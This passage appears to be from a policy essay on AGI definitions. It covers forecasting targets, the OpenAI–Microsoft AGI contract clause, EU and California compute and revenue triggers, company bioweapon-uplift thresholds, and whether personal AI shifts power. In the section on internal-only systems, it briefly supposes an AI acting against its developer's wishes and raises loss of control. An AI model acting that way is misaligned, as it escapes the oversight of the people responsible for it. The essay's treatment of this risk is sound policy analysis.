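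People can find it easier to agree on whether a narrower economic target has been met. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes the first rounds of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which used specific questions instead of vague ones about AGI. One was when self-driving cars would account for 20% of American ride-hailing trips. People could answer this by counting trips, and the result would matter to drivers. A company could temporarily raise the share by subsidising fares, but it would have to subsidise a great many rides. We would learn little about AI in general from this question because it covers deployment in only one trade, but we would learn more from a dozen like it.

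#### Individual uplift

A forecast of uplift should in principle track consequences better than a benchmark, because uplift includes the person's mistakes and the time they spend checking the AI's work. But uplift is much harder to agree on, because someone who wants a high number can choose the tasks and the baseline that produce one.

A forecaster could fix the method in advance by asking, for example, "By the end of 2028, will an independent randomized trial of at least 100 experienced accountants find that they complete at least twice as much work of equal quality with AI as with 2025 software?" This question would be fairly clear and hard to game. But the answer could be "no" because nobody paid for the trial, or because accountants refused to work without AI, as some programmers did in METR's study. The forecaster could instead make the question conditional on a trial taking place,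 but without a trial, nobody would find out who was right.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a much looser question about individuals, namely whether AI will make Americans better or worse at several things over 20 years. Among the experts, 72.7% expected people to get better at solving problems and 58.3% expected them to get better at making decisions, while 68.4% expected them to get worse at forming meaningful relationships. Members of the public were much less optimistic about problem-solving and decisions. These answers are hard to interpret because "better at solving problems" could mean with or without AI's help. Someone who relies on AI every day could get better at solving problems with it and worse at solving them alone.

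Another weakness of uplift as a target for AGI is that it can fall once AI does the whole job. A falling figure could therefore mean either that AI progress had stalled or that AI had become much more capable.

| Target | Can people agree? | Early enough? | Tracks consequences? | Hard to game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | yes, if the rules and software are fixed beforehand | yes, often on the day of release | weakly | no, unless the questions stay secret |
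| World growth of 10% | mostly, but not on the cause | no | yes | yes |
| AI's share of one market | yes, if companies publish their figures | partly | yes, within that market | partly |
| Uplift in a trial | only with an agreed method | partly, since trials take months | yes, while people still do the work | yes, if outsiders run it |

Benchmarks do best on the first two tests, so a capability-based definition works better for forecasting a date. They do worst on consequences, and adding more benchmarks wouldn't fix that.

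### Why effects come later

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that some AI system will be able to do most office work by the end of 2030. If there is such a system, she thinks there is a 30% chance that businesses will be using it widely by that date. Then:

chance of wide use = chance of capability × chance of wide use given capability = 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18

A forecaster might think the capability is more likely than not by 2030, but put the chance of wide use by then at only 18%. If she also expects an 80% chance of capability by the end of 2035, and a 70% chance of wide use given capability, the chance of wide use rises to 56%. Her forecast for wide use therefore passes 50% between 2030 and 2035, after her forecast for capability. She could truthfully give different dates for the arrival of AGI, depending on whether it is defined by capability or by wide use.

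The 30% depends on when the capability arrives, because an early system has more time to spread. She might place half of the 60% before the end of 2028, with a 50% chance of wide use by 2030, and the other half in 2029 and 2030, with a 10% chance. The total is still 18% (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.18), but most of it depends on an early breakthrough. If no such system exists by the end of 2028, she should lower her forecast sharply.

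Publishing both factors is also more useful than publishing only the 18%. A 90% chance of capability with a 20% chance of use gives 18%, and so does a 20% chance of capability with a 90% chance of use. In the first case, laws and habits are holding back a technology that almost certainly works, and a government can influence how fast it spreads. In the second, the technology probably won't work by then, but if it does, almost everyone will have it before officials can respond. Separate factors also make the forecast easier to update. A strong new model might raise the chance of capability from 60% to 80%, which would raise the chance of wide use from 18% to 24%. A law that settled who pays for AI's mistakes might instead double the chance of use from 30% to 60%, which would raise the chance of wide use to 36%.

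The multiplication works only for effects that need the full capability, and many don't. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is comparable to agriculture, and level 10 to the rise of humans. The experts gave these three levels an average combined chance of 70%, but their AGI forecasts imply only about a 20% chance by 2039. The panel apparently expects AI to matter as much as electricity well before it outperforms top professionals in every office occupation, so someone who waited for AGI in this sense would miss most of the change.

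### If effects are what people care about

One reply is that people should forecast AI's effects and leave capability to engineers, because few people outside AI companies plan their lives around a test score. Ezra Karger, who leads the institute's panel, justifies it by pointing to two possible effects: AI could automate an appreciable share of white-collar tasks, or use a tenth of America's electricity. The commenter on the Samotsvety post also wanted forecasts of economic growth, or of AI's share of what the economy spends on production, instead of the Turing test.

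Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the usual objection to defining AGI by its impact, which is that nobody can check whether a system meets the definition when it is released. This matters for announcing AGI but much less for forecasting, because forecasters can estimate growth in 2035 today. A finance ministry that wants to know about tax revenue in 2035 should therefore ask about 2035 directly rather than try to work out the answer from a date for AGI.

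If forecasters are wrong about growth in 2035, nobody will know until 2035. Forecasts of capability can be checked much sooner. When the institute's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours, with 80% success. The median expert expected this time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with more than seven months of the year left. The forecast was not yet wrong, but it already looked too low, and the experts could learn from that within weeks. Early measures of capability therefore help even people who care only about effects, because they show whether forecasters tend to underestimate or overestimate the pace of progress.

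Some serious consequences also don't require wide use. An AI that could do most of the research at an AI company would have only a few thousand users and would hardly show up in a business survey, but it could speed up everything that follows. One criminal could also do serious harm by using a dangerous skill only once. For these risks, the forecaster should look at capability and at who has access, instead of multiplying by the 30% in the example.

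### Several dates instead of one

Todd would prefer people to replace "AGI" with more precise milestones. He points to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that uses a series of them. Its "Automated Coder" could replace an AGI project's whole software engineering staff, its "Superhuman AI Researcher" could fully automate AI research, and a later system would at least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Todd's own list includes AI that can do most remote work at no more than a skilled human's cost, and AI that automates the production of its own chips, solar panels and software. He gives about a 25% chance that AI will be able to automate AI research before 2029.

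Milestones like these are an improvement because each is linked to a particular consequence. Automating AI research affects the speed of later progress, while cheap remote work affects wages. Transformative AI is defined by the size of the change, so the definition doesn't specify which ability causes it.

A precise definition isn't always easy to check, though. The AI Futures Project defines one milestone as an AI researcher whose lead over the best human researcher is twice the best human's lead over the median researcher. There is no agreed scale for measuring either lead. Todd suggests counting research as automated when a company's progress would slow more if it stopped using the AI than if it fired all its human researchers. The test is clear, but no company will run it, and outsiders would have to rely on the company's own account.

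Splitting one question into many also leaves fewer forecasters for each. About 1,900 people have answered Metaculus' question on when the first general AI system will arrive, but only 28 have forecast what share of Americans will have jobs five years after AGI. Their median answer was 39.7% of the population, compared with roughly 60% in recent years. That would be an enormous change, and policymakers have far more use for this number than for a date.

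Answers to separate questions can contradict each other too. The median gap on Metaculus between weak AGI and superintelligence is 28 months. Adding that to the September 2027 forecast for weak AGI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the forecast for the first general AI system. Medians from different groups don't add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the question about the gap. But the order makes some sense, because the general AI question requires a robot that can build a model Ferrari, and an AI could exceed people at all intellectual work before any robot learned to do that.

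Several measures are probably most useful as a small set that runs from what AI can do to the effects it has, with the same people forecasting all of them. For office work, the set could be a benchmark score achieved with specified software, the share of firms that let AI complete a particular task without a person redoing it, and employment in the occupation concerned. Forecasters would make two forecasts for each of the last two measures, one overall and one assuming the benchmark is beaten first. The Census Bureau's change of wording in October 2026 shows a risk for the second measure, because answers to a survey question about AI use stop being comparable if the question is reworded. Anyone setting up such a forecast should say in advance what happens to the forecast question if the survey changes.

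## Can contracts, laws and safety rules use deployment or individual gain as a trigger?

A trigger is a condition that changes somebody's rights or duties when it is met. Contracts and laws already use deployment as a trigger, measured by revenue and user numbers. Individual gain works as a trigger in safety rules, where AI developers test how much a model could help someone make a weapon. None of these triggers depends on a definition of AGI. The best-known contract that did depend on one, between OpenAI and Microsoft, caused years of tension before the companies dropped the condition in April 2026.

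### What AGI would have ended for Microsoft

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a commentary written before the April revision, says this was probably an easy concession at the time.

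Microsoft and OpenAI's 36-page contract became public as an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", nearly the same wording as OpenAI's Charter. Proving that a system met this definition would have required listing the economically valuable kinds of work, comparing the system with people on each, and deciding how many count as "most".

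In practice, OpenAI didn't have to prove any of this to an outsider. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration. OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early, because AGI would free it from Microsoft's claims. Futurism, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that some Microsoft executives had never wanted the clause and thought it "arbitrary and unenforceable", but accepted it because Microsoft was so far behind in AI in 2019. OpenAI executives reportedly discussed declaring AGI after releasing a coding agent that was better than an advanced human programmer. Programming is only one occupation, so Microsoft would have had a good argument that such an agent didn't meet the definition, but it might have needed a long lawsuit to establish that.

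The companies added a financial test in an agreement from 2023, which they did not publish. The technology news site The Information described it in December 2024 from documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Accounts of the test differ:

- Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a summary in which OpenAI achieves AGI only when its systems have "the ability to generate" the maximum profits its earliest investors can receive, about $100 billion in total.
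- The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents the $100 billion as an addition to the older test of outperforming humans.
- Futurism describes a separate milestone, "sufficient AGI", which OpenAI could declare once its models were capable of generating the maximum returns.

The word "ability" made the trigger harder to check. If the systems had to have earned $100 billion already, an accountant could verify it, though the systems probably wouldn't have met that threshold for many years. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. If the systems only had to be able to earn that much, someone would have to forecast their profits, which depend on how long customers keep buying, what competitors charge and what computing power costs. A price cut by a rival could then have changed whether an OpenAI system was AGI.

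The $100 billion threshold makes more sense as a way to divide money than as a measure of intelligence, since it matches the point at which early investors would have received everything they were owed. A test of ability could have been worse for Microsoft than a test of actual earnings, because Microsoft could have lost its rights before receiving its share.

### From a panel of experts to a date

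In October 2025 the companies took the final decision away from OpenAI. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. AGI also mattered less than before, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Microsoft would still have lost three things:

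- exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, along with the exclusive right of Azure, its cloud service, to host OpenAI's models for outside developers
- access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, including models meant only for internal use, which would otherwise last until 2030
- a share of OpenAI's revenue

OpenAI owed Microsoft about 20% of its sales, according to Reuters, or about $2 billion on every $10 billion. A vote by the panel would have ended the payments.

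The panel dealt with the objection that OpenAI was judging its own claim, but its experts would still have needed a definition. According to a February 2026 joint statement quoted by Willison, the contract's definition and the process for applying it had not changed. In the October announcement, the companies did not explain how they would choose the panel or what evidence it would consider.

Microsoft and OpenAI used a measurable limit elsewhere in the same agreement. Microsoft could pursue AGI independently, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI declared it, its models would face limits on computing power. Both companies could check those limits without agreeing on what intelligence is.

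On 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the AGI condition in their contract with dates and a cap on payments. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but that the licence would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would pay Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison concluded from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Greg Brockman's remark in September that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract supports him.

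| Version | Who decided | What someone had to prove | Why it was hard to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | OpenAI | a system outperforms humans at most valuable work | no agreed measure, and OpenAI gained from a "yes" |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | OpenAI | its systems could generate about $100 billion for early investors | it depended on a forecast of profits |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then a panel | the system meets the definition in the contract | no public rules for the panel |
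| April 2026 | nobody | the date and the total paid | nothing depends on AGI |

### Triggers that both sides can observe

Reuters compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, whose investors receive payments in return for agreeing to lose money if a disaster happens. Early bonds were vague about what counted, and after a hurricane in 2008 a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years disputing what their bond covered. Newer bonds use conditions that are easier to observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Similarly, companies that buy the makers of experimental drugs often promise an extra payment if the US Food and Drug Administration approves the drug by a certain date.

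Some measures of deployment, such as audited revenue, are easy to check. OpenAI and Microsoft could have agreed, for example, that exclusivity would end after OpenAI's first year with $100 billion in audited revenue. That would have settled who gets paid, but it wouldn't have kept AGI out of the original licence. A laboratory could build an extremely capable system, use it only for its own research and earn nothing from it, and the partner's exclusive rights would continue. The April agreement also gives up the aim of keeping AGI out, because Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 whatever OpenAI builds.

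Individual gain is a worse trigger for a contract. Suppose the bookkeeper's supplier may double its price once the AI lets her serve three times as many firms as she could without it. The two sides would have to agree on how many she could have served without it, including whether to assume she would have used ordinary accounting software. She could also keep the lower price by stopping just short of that number. If the supplier charged per firm instead, nobody would need to know how much of her growth came from the AI.

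AGI may still appear in newer deals. In early 2026, while the terms were still under negotiation, The Information reported that Amazon might invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. It would pay $15 billion at first, and the other $35 billion could depend on OpenAI either reaching AGI or going public. Anyone can see whether a company has gone public, so the condition would cause little trouble if that happened first. Otherwise OpenAI would again benefit from declaring AGI, this time by receiving money. Reuters reported that Altman told CNBC OpenAI isn't making new deals that stop when it reaches AGI. A payment that starts at AGI is consistent with that, but someone would still have to judge whether OpenAI had reached it.

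### Laws that mention AGI and laws that avoid it

The US Congress used the term AGI in the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year, which became law in December 2025. Section 1535, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), orders the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI. The committee must propose a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", and study whether adversaries of the United States are pursuing AGI.

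Section 1535 defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) used a description from IBM to explain the term. An earlier bill, summarised in Congress Docket's *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee*, would have put AGI in the committee's name.

The missing definition does little harm because the committee only studies and plans. It meets at least once every three months, reports to Congress by 31 January 2027, and loses its authority at the end of that year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, who reviewed the act for a legal institute, count the committee among the act's most notable AI provisions. But no company gains or loses anything if the members disagree about whether a system is AGI. If Congress used the same words to require a licence for AGI,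 companies would soon be arguing in court about what counts as AGI.

The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", a much wider category than AGI. The Act requires such a model to display "significant generality" and to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". This definition is based on capability, like the one Morris and colleagues proposed with their principle of potential over deployment, but it requires far less capability. Under the guidelines described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

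### Compute and reach in the EU's AI Act

The Act places additional obligations on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model is in this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act sets out two ways to classify it.

Under the automatic route, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, points out that notice may be due before training has finished. The provider can argue that the model isn't that capable, but has to prove it. If the Commission disagrees, the extra obligations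 apply from the moment the model reached the threshold.

Under the other route, the Commission can classify a model that falls below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It considers criteria listed in Annex XIII, including the training data, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use, and its number of business and private users. One criterion is a high impact on the European market because of the model's reach. The annex presumes this once the model has been available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.

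Passing 10²⁵ operations places a model in the group unless the provider successfully objects. Reaching 10,000 business users, however, establishes only one of the criteria, and the Commission still has to weigh the others. Deployment therefore has a supporting role in the EU's approach.

*Recital 111*, part of the Act's official explanation, describes compute as one approximation of a model's capability and says officials should adjust the threshold and add benchmarks. It also says that people may understand a model's full abilities better after its release. Regulators therefore start with compute, which the developer knows before release, and can later add what they learn from the model's use.

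Compute has several weaknesses:

- Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. The Commission can change the number, but probably only after such models exist.
- A company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A much smaller amount of extra training could still add a dangerous skill.
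- The category is relative to the most advanced models. When better models appear, an older one may no longer match them, and its provider could argue that it has left the group even though it is no safer than before.

The Act closes one loophole. A developer might use a large model to write training examples for a small one, but Recital 111 counts the compute used to generate them.

Reach has different weaknesses. A business that registers and never returns counts as much as one that relies on the model all day. A provider that sold its model to five software companies, whose products served 50,000 businesses, might have only five registered business users. The Commission could consider those 50,000 businesses in its overall decision, but the presumption might not apply.

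Reach is also a good measure of some risks but a poor measure of others. A mediocre model that drafts contracts for 10,000 businesses could repeat the same legal error thousands of times, whatever its training compute. A model that only a dozen biologists use could be far more dangerous while hardly affecting the market.

### California's combination of compute and revenue

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting that of affiliated companies, have heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

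Revenue measures deployment only loosely, because it describes the company rather than the model. A firm could earn $500 million from advertising and have released its first large AI model last month. A start-up with little revenue could train an equally capable model and avoid the heavier duties. A revenue threshold is a reasonable way to protect small companies from large compliance costs, but it doesn't measure risk.

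The same law also covers what AI could help a person do. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a model giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The law doesn't specify how to measure such help, but it requires the large developers to set their own thresholds, and some already had them.

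### Thresholds by uplift in safety frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntary frameworks that require stronger protections once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. For biological and chemical weapons, these levels describe uplift. Both companies revise their frameworks, and the wording below comes from the 2025 versions.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
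| OpenAI | "High": the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | "Critical": the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process itself when connected to equipment |
| Anthropic | the model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them | the model substantially increases what a moderately resourced state programme with expert teams can do |

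Like an empowerment-based definition of AGI, these thresholds specify whose performance counts (a novice, an expert or a state programme) and compare it with a baseline. OpenAI's baseline for the lower threshold is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A control group today can only approximate that by avoiding AI tools while using an internet increasingly full of AI.

Unlike an empowerment-based definition, the thresholds cover only a few harmful tasks and concern what a person could do with the model in a test, whether or not anyone has done it. They therefore measure potential, even though they describe it through its effect on people, and a company can test for them before release.

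Limiting the thresholds to harmful tasks makes sense because gain is usually good. The bookkeeper's threefold increase poses no danger that would justify extra security, and a safety rule that applied to any large gain would penalise developers for making useful products. It would also miss a model that helped only a few people but helped them build a weapon.

OpenAI's staff run automated tests, then more detailed studies such as tests by experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Anthropic's staff write a report on a model's capabilities, with comments from inside and outside the company, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

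The companies therefore judge their own models, as OpenAI once did under its contract with Microsoft. Declaring AGI would have saved OpenAI money, whereas deciding that a model has crossed a safety threshold costs a company money and may delay the model's release. An outside check would help in both cases, although under safety rules the likely mistake is deciding that a model hasn't crossed a threshold when it has.

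Both companies have sometimes acted without proof that a model had crossed the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached its lower threshold. OpenAI did something similar two months later with ChatGPT agent, which can use a computer to carry out tasks. Acting without proof makes the trigger easier to apply, since researchers no longer need to show a precise amount of uplift. It also leads to more false alarms, which can keep legitimate biologists from getting useful help.

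Uplift is difficult to measure. In one of Anthropic's tests, people who wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons scored about 63% with Claude Opus 4 and about 25% with only the internet, an uplift of roughly 2.5 times. The laboratory trial with 153 novices found no clear benefit from models of the same period. It is much easier to produce a good plan with a chatbot than a successful experiment, so a company that tested only plans could overestimate the danger. If it tested only laboratory work, it could notice too late that planning had become easy.

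Even an exact ratio would not give the size of the risk. A simple estimate is:

extra successes = people who try × chance of success without AI × (uplift − 1)

If 200 people try and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance without AI, a 2.5-fold uplift adds 0.3 expected successes (200 × 0.001 × 1.5). If their chance without AI is 1 in 100,000, the same uplift adds 0.003. The number of people who try depends on who has access to the model, and may rise if the model makes the attempt look easier. Deployment therefore affects the total risk even when the threshold is about uplift. A company can reduce the risk by limiting a model to users it has checked, without making the model less capable.

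### What each trigger costs and how people can avoid it

| Trigger | Is it clear? | When does it apply? | Cost of measuring | How someone could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ training operations | yes | possibly before training ends | low | training more efficiently, or modifying an existing model |
| 10,000 business users | fairly | after release | low | selling through a few other companies |
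| $500 million in revenue | yes | after sales | very low | staying small |
| ability to earn $100 billion | no | whenever someone accepts the forecast | high | changing the forecast |
| experts' verdict on AGI | only as clear as the definition | after the developer's declaration | moderate | never making the declaration |
| uplift in making weapons | partly | before release, if the tests are finished | high | testing without getting the model's best work |

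Triggers that count something companies already record, such as operations, accounts or sales, are clear and easy to apply, but none of them measures the danger the rule is meant to address. Uplift tests come much closer, but they need volunteers, experts and weeks or months of work. Their results also depend heavily on how well the testers use the model, so a team that wanted a low number could give volunteers little training.

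Rules can use training compute to pick out the few models that deserve attention, then require detailed tests to find which of them are dangerous. Under the EU's system, the provider of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has to evaluate it, which spares thousands of small developers the cost. A compute threshold would miss a small model with a dangerous skill, so the rules also need something like the European Commission's power to classify individual models. The Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in that judgement.

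### Systems that never leave the laboratory

A deployment trigger misses a system that a company uses only internally, because the system has no customers, revenue or registered business users. Such a system could still speed up the company's research or be stolen, and it might act against its developer's wishes before anyone outside has heard of it. OpenAI's research organisation already relies heavily on agents, and internal models were valuable enough to be mentioned separately in the October 2025 contract.

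A trigger based on release also gives developers a reason to delay release. If duties begin with the first customer, a company can postpone them by using its best model only internally, and it may gain more from using that model for research than from selling it. The public would then know less about the most capable systems than about those already released.

The EU's rules cover part of this gap. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains when a company that builds its own model into its own AI system has placed that model on the market. It makes an exception for purely internal processes, but only if they aren't essential to a product or service for others, nobody's rights are affected, and the model has no systemic risk, which rules out a developer's most advanced models. But the Act covers the EU market, and an American company that used a model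 only in its American offices might never enter that market. California goes further by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and to send the state regular summaries.

A defender of deployment triggers can reply that no single trigger has to cover every risk. Deployment triggers do suit most ordinary harms. Bad medical advice from a chatbot or a flaw in widely used business software does more damage as more people rely on it, and none if nobody outside the company uses it. User numbers are therefore a sensible trigger for duties such as handling complaints and reporting faults. For weapons, the relevant facts are how much the model could help and who can get hold of it, including a thief. For automated AI research and loss of control, the risk depends on the model's capability and what it can access inside the company, so the duties have to begin during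 development. OpenAI's 2025 framework does this at its "Critical" level, requiring protections before the model is finished.

Separate triggers cost more than a single one and give officials more boundaries to defend. Some laboratory models will fall between them, because a company may not know which risk applies until it has tested the model for all of them. Officials can see the effects of deployment directly, by counting users or reading financial accounts, but they mostly learn about internal use from the developer. A rule on internal use therefore needs inspections, protected whistleblowers or outside evaluators with access to the company's systems, which a rule based on sales mostly doesn't need.

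## Does giving each person a capable AI give people more power?

A capable AI usually increases what a person can do, but it may not give them more power. Power here means the ability to get what they want even when others want something different, so it also depends on who controls the AI, what everyone else can do with theirs, and whether other people still need the person's work. So far, many people who use AI report gains, while young people looking for work in the occupations most exposed to AI seem to be worse off.

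### The case for wide access

Altman and Pachocki argue that concentrated power makes societies fragile, while widely shared power makes them "more resilient, adaptable, and free". They say history shows this but give no examples. They compare resilience to AI with road safety, since cars became broadly beneficial only because societies added seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. If many people have capable AI, more of them can work on similar safeguards for AI.

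Wide access would also help people keep setting the goals, as OpenAI promises in its plan. If a billion people direct their own assistants, no company or government has to choose goals for all of them.

OpenAI has a financial interest in this argument because it sells access to AI, but Vitalik Buterin, who is outside the AI companies, makes a similar one. He co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and has his own long-standing commitment to decentralised technology. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues that people should speed up technologies that distribute power and that help defenders more than attackers. He wants AI to be a tool rather than a highly autonomous agent, and compares such tools to "mecha suits for the human mind", after the robots that people wear in science fiction. He says a tool that regularly responds to its user won't cause a catastrophe unless the user wants one,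 whereas an independent agent might.

Buterin illustrates resilience with an imagined pandemic in 2042. People's pocket air testers receive an update that detects the new virus, and open-source instructions for a vaccine are due within weeks. A man with an immune condition gets recommendations for the safest restaurants from an assistant running on his own device. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay home if they test positive. These precautions and good air filtering end the outbreak in two months. The story assumes that most people own such devices and trust them, but it shows how many individual decisions could replace a central order.

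### Giving everyone more capacity for harm

An AI that helps people do more good can also help them do more harm. If a billion people have a capable AI and one in a million would use it for a catastrophic attack, there are 1,000 potential attackers. Other users' gains, such as better business plans, don't remove this danger, because somebody still has to block the attacks.

Buterin accepts this, and criticises people who want to decentralise technology without caring whether it favours defence. Where attacking is easier than defending, he expects either catastrophe or a protector who takes power permanently, so decentralising technology carelessly could end up concentrating power.

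According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026), a September report from Anthropic covers AI misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases included scams, cyberattacks, weapons development and the surveillance of 25 million SIM cards. Surveillance on that scale was probably the work of an organisation rather than one person, which suggests that AI strengthens groups that already have some power as well as individuals.

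Defenders can reply that they gain from AI too, and can get a head start. Altman wants to use new models quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure, and to develop countermeasures that work against any pathogen. This argument is more convincing for software, where one fix can protect millions of computers, than for biology, where someone has to manufacture and distribute the protection. Companies can also withhold only the most dangerous abilities, which is the purpose of the uplift thresholds in their safety rules.

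Buterin would add legal liability for the people who use AI, and also for the companies that develop or offer it, because those companies can afford to pay. If he became convinced that stronger measures were needed, he would support the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. In one design, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three major international bodies all signed an authorisation every week. This would centralise a lot of power, although Buterin advocates decentralisation. But the signatures would apply to every such chip at once, so nobody could use them to switch off a single rival.

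### Who controls the AI

OpenAI would have much finer control over a personal AGI than Buterin's international bodies would have over chips. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that Altman proposes to counter concentrated power by giving people access to AI, not by having a range of competing providers. OpenAI could therefore remain a central provider while presenting itself as decentralising power. TechEDT's *OpenAI outlines vision for a personal AI assistant for everyone* adds that the company would still decide how the AI works, which safeguards apply and which capabilities to introduce.

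With the AI, the bookkeeper's monthly fees rose from $5,000 to $10,500, even though competition cut her fee per firm from $500 to $350. If she gave up the AI and went back to ten firms, she would earn $3,500. Her supplier could therefore charge almost $7,000 a month and she would still be better off with the AI than without it. At that price she would be left with about $3,500, which is less than she earned before AI existed. Her uplift in firms served would be 3 whatever the supplier charged.

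Competition is the best answer to this objection. If several companies sell similar AI, none of them can charge nearly that much. An open model that she can run on her own computer would protect her from high prices even if she never used it. Suppose it would let her serve twenty firms and earn $7,000. Her supplier could then charge no more than about $3,500 for the better AI. Nobody could take away her copy of the open model, either. The assistant Buterin imagines is this kind of model, although he thinks there is a high chance that the most powerful models will be closed.

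Public control could also help. Altman's first principle is that people should make key decisions about AI through democratic processes rather than leave them to laboratories alone. Altman and Pachocki also call for public oversight and an international organisation that could slow development if necessary. The Decoder finds it unclear how this would work while AI laboratories spend millions on political lobbying. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) suggests OpenAI's stand against concentrated power could be a response to political pressure and the prospect of regulation. OpenAI's promise of democratic control gives users no power until somebody outside the company can overrule it.

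### When everybody gains at once

Suppose a town has 300 firms and 30 bookkeepers, each serving ten firms. The bookkeepers all get the same AI, which lets each of them serve thirty. The town still has only 300 firms, so ten bookkeepers could do all the work, leaving 20 without clients. If all 30 share the work equally instead, and fees fall by 30%, each earns $3,500 for 13 hours of work a week, compared with $5,000 for 40 hours before. They earn more per hour but less in total, and none has gained an advantage over the others. Most of the benefit goes to the firms, through lower fees.

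Many gains from AI don't depend on having an advantage over other people. Understanding a medical bill is just as useful if the neighbours understand theirs. Equal access can also narrow the gap in power between two sides. A tenant who could never afford a lawyer may gain more from an AI that explains the lease than a landlord who already has a lawyer. Whether giving everyone AI changes relative power therefore depends on what each side lacked before.

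The answer also depends on people having equal access, which they don't yet. The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026) reports that India ranks second in total use of Anthropic's model but 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person. In the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that the gap in use between countries was growing slightly. The 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45%. Within the United States, the gap between states was shrinking. These figures cover only Anthropic's products, and people in poorer countries may use others.

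Skill may widen the gap too. In the same study, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about four percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, after controlling for the task, the model and the country. They may have learned to use Claude better, but people who got poor results may also have stopped using it, which would make the remaining users look more skilled. Claude judged which conversations succeeded.

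Altman has suggested giving everyone a share of computing power, which he calls "universal basic compute". Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, object that this treats a chance to direct a big computer as if it could meet all of a person's needs. If people could sell their share, it would work more like an income whose value depended on the price of computing.

### If the AI can work without the person

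Imagine now that the bookkeeper is an employee and that her employer owns the AI. The employer can afford to pay her at most what it would lose if she left. Before AI that was $5,000 a month, and now it depends on how well the AI works alone:

| What the AI can do alone | Fees with her | Fees without her | The most she is worth to her employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | $10,500 | $0 | $10,500 |
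| serve 25 firms | $10,500 | $8,750 | $1,750 |

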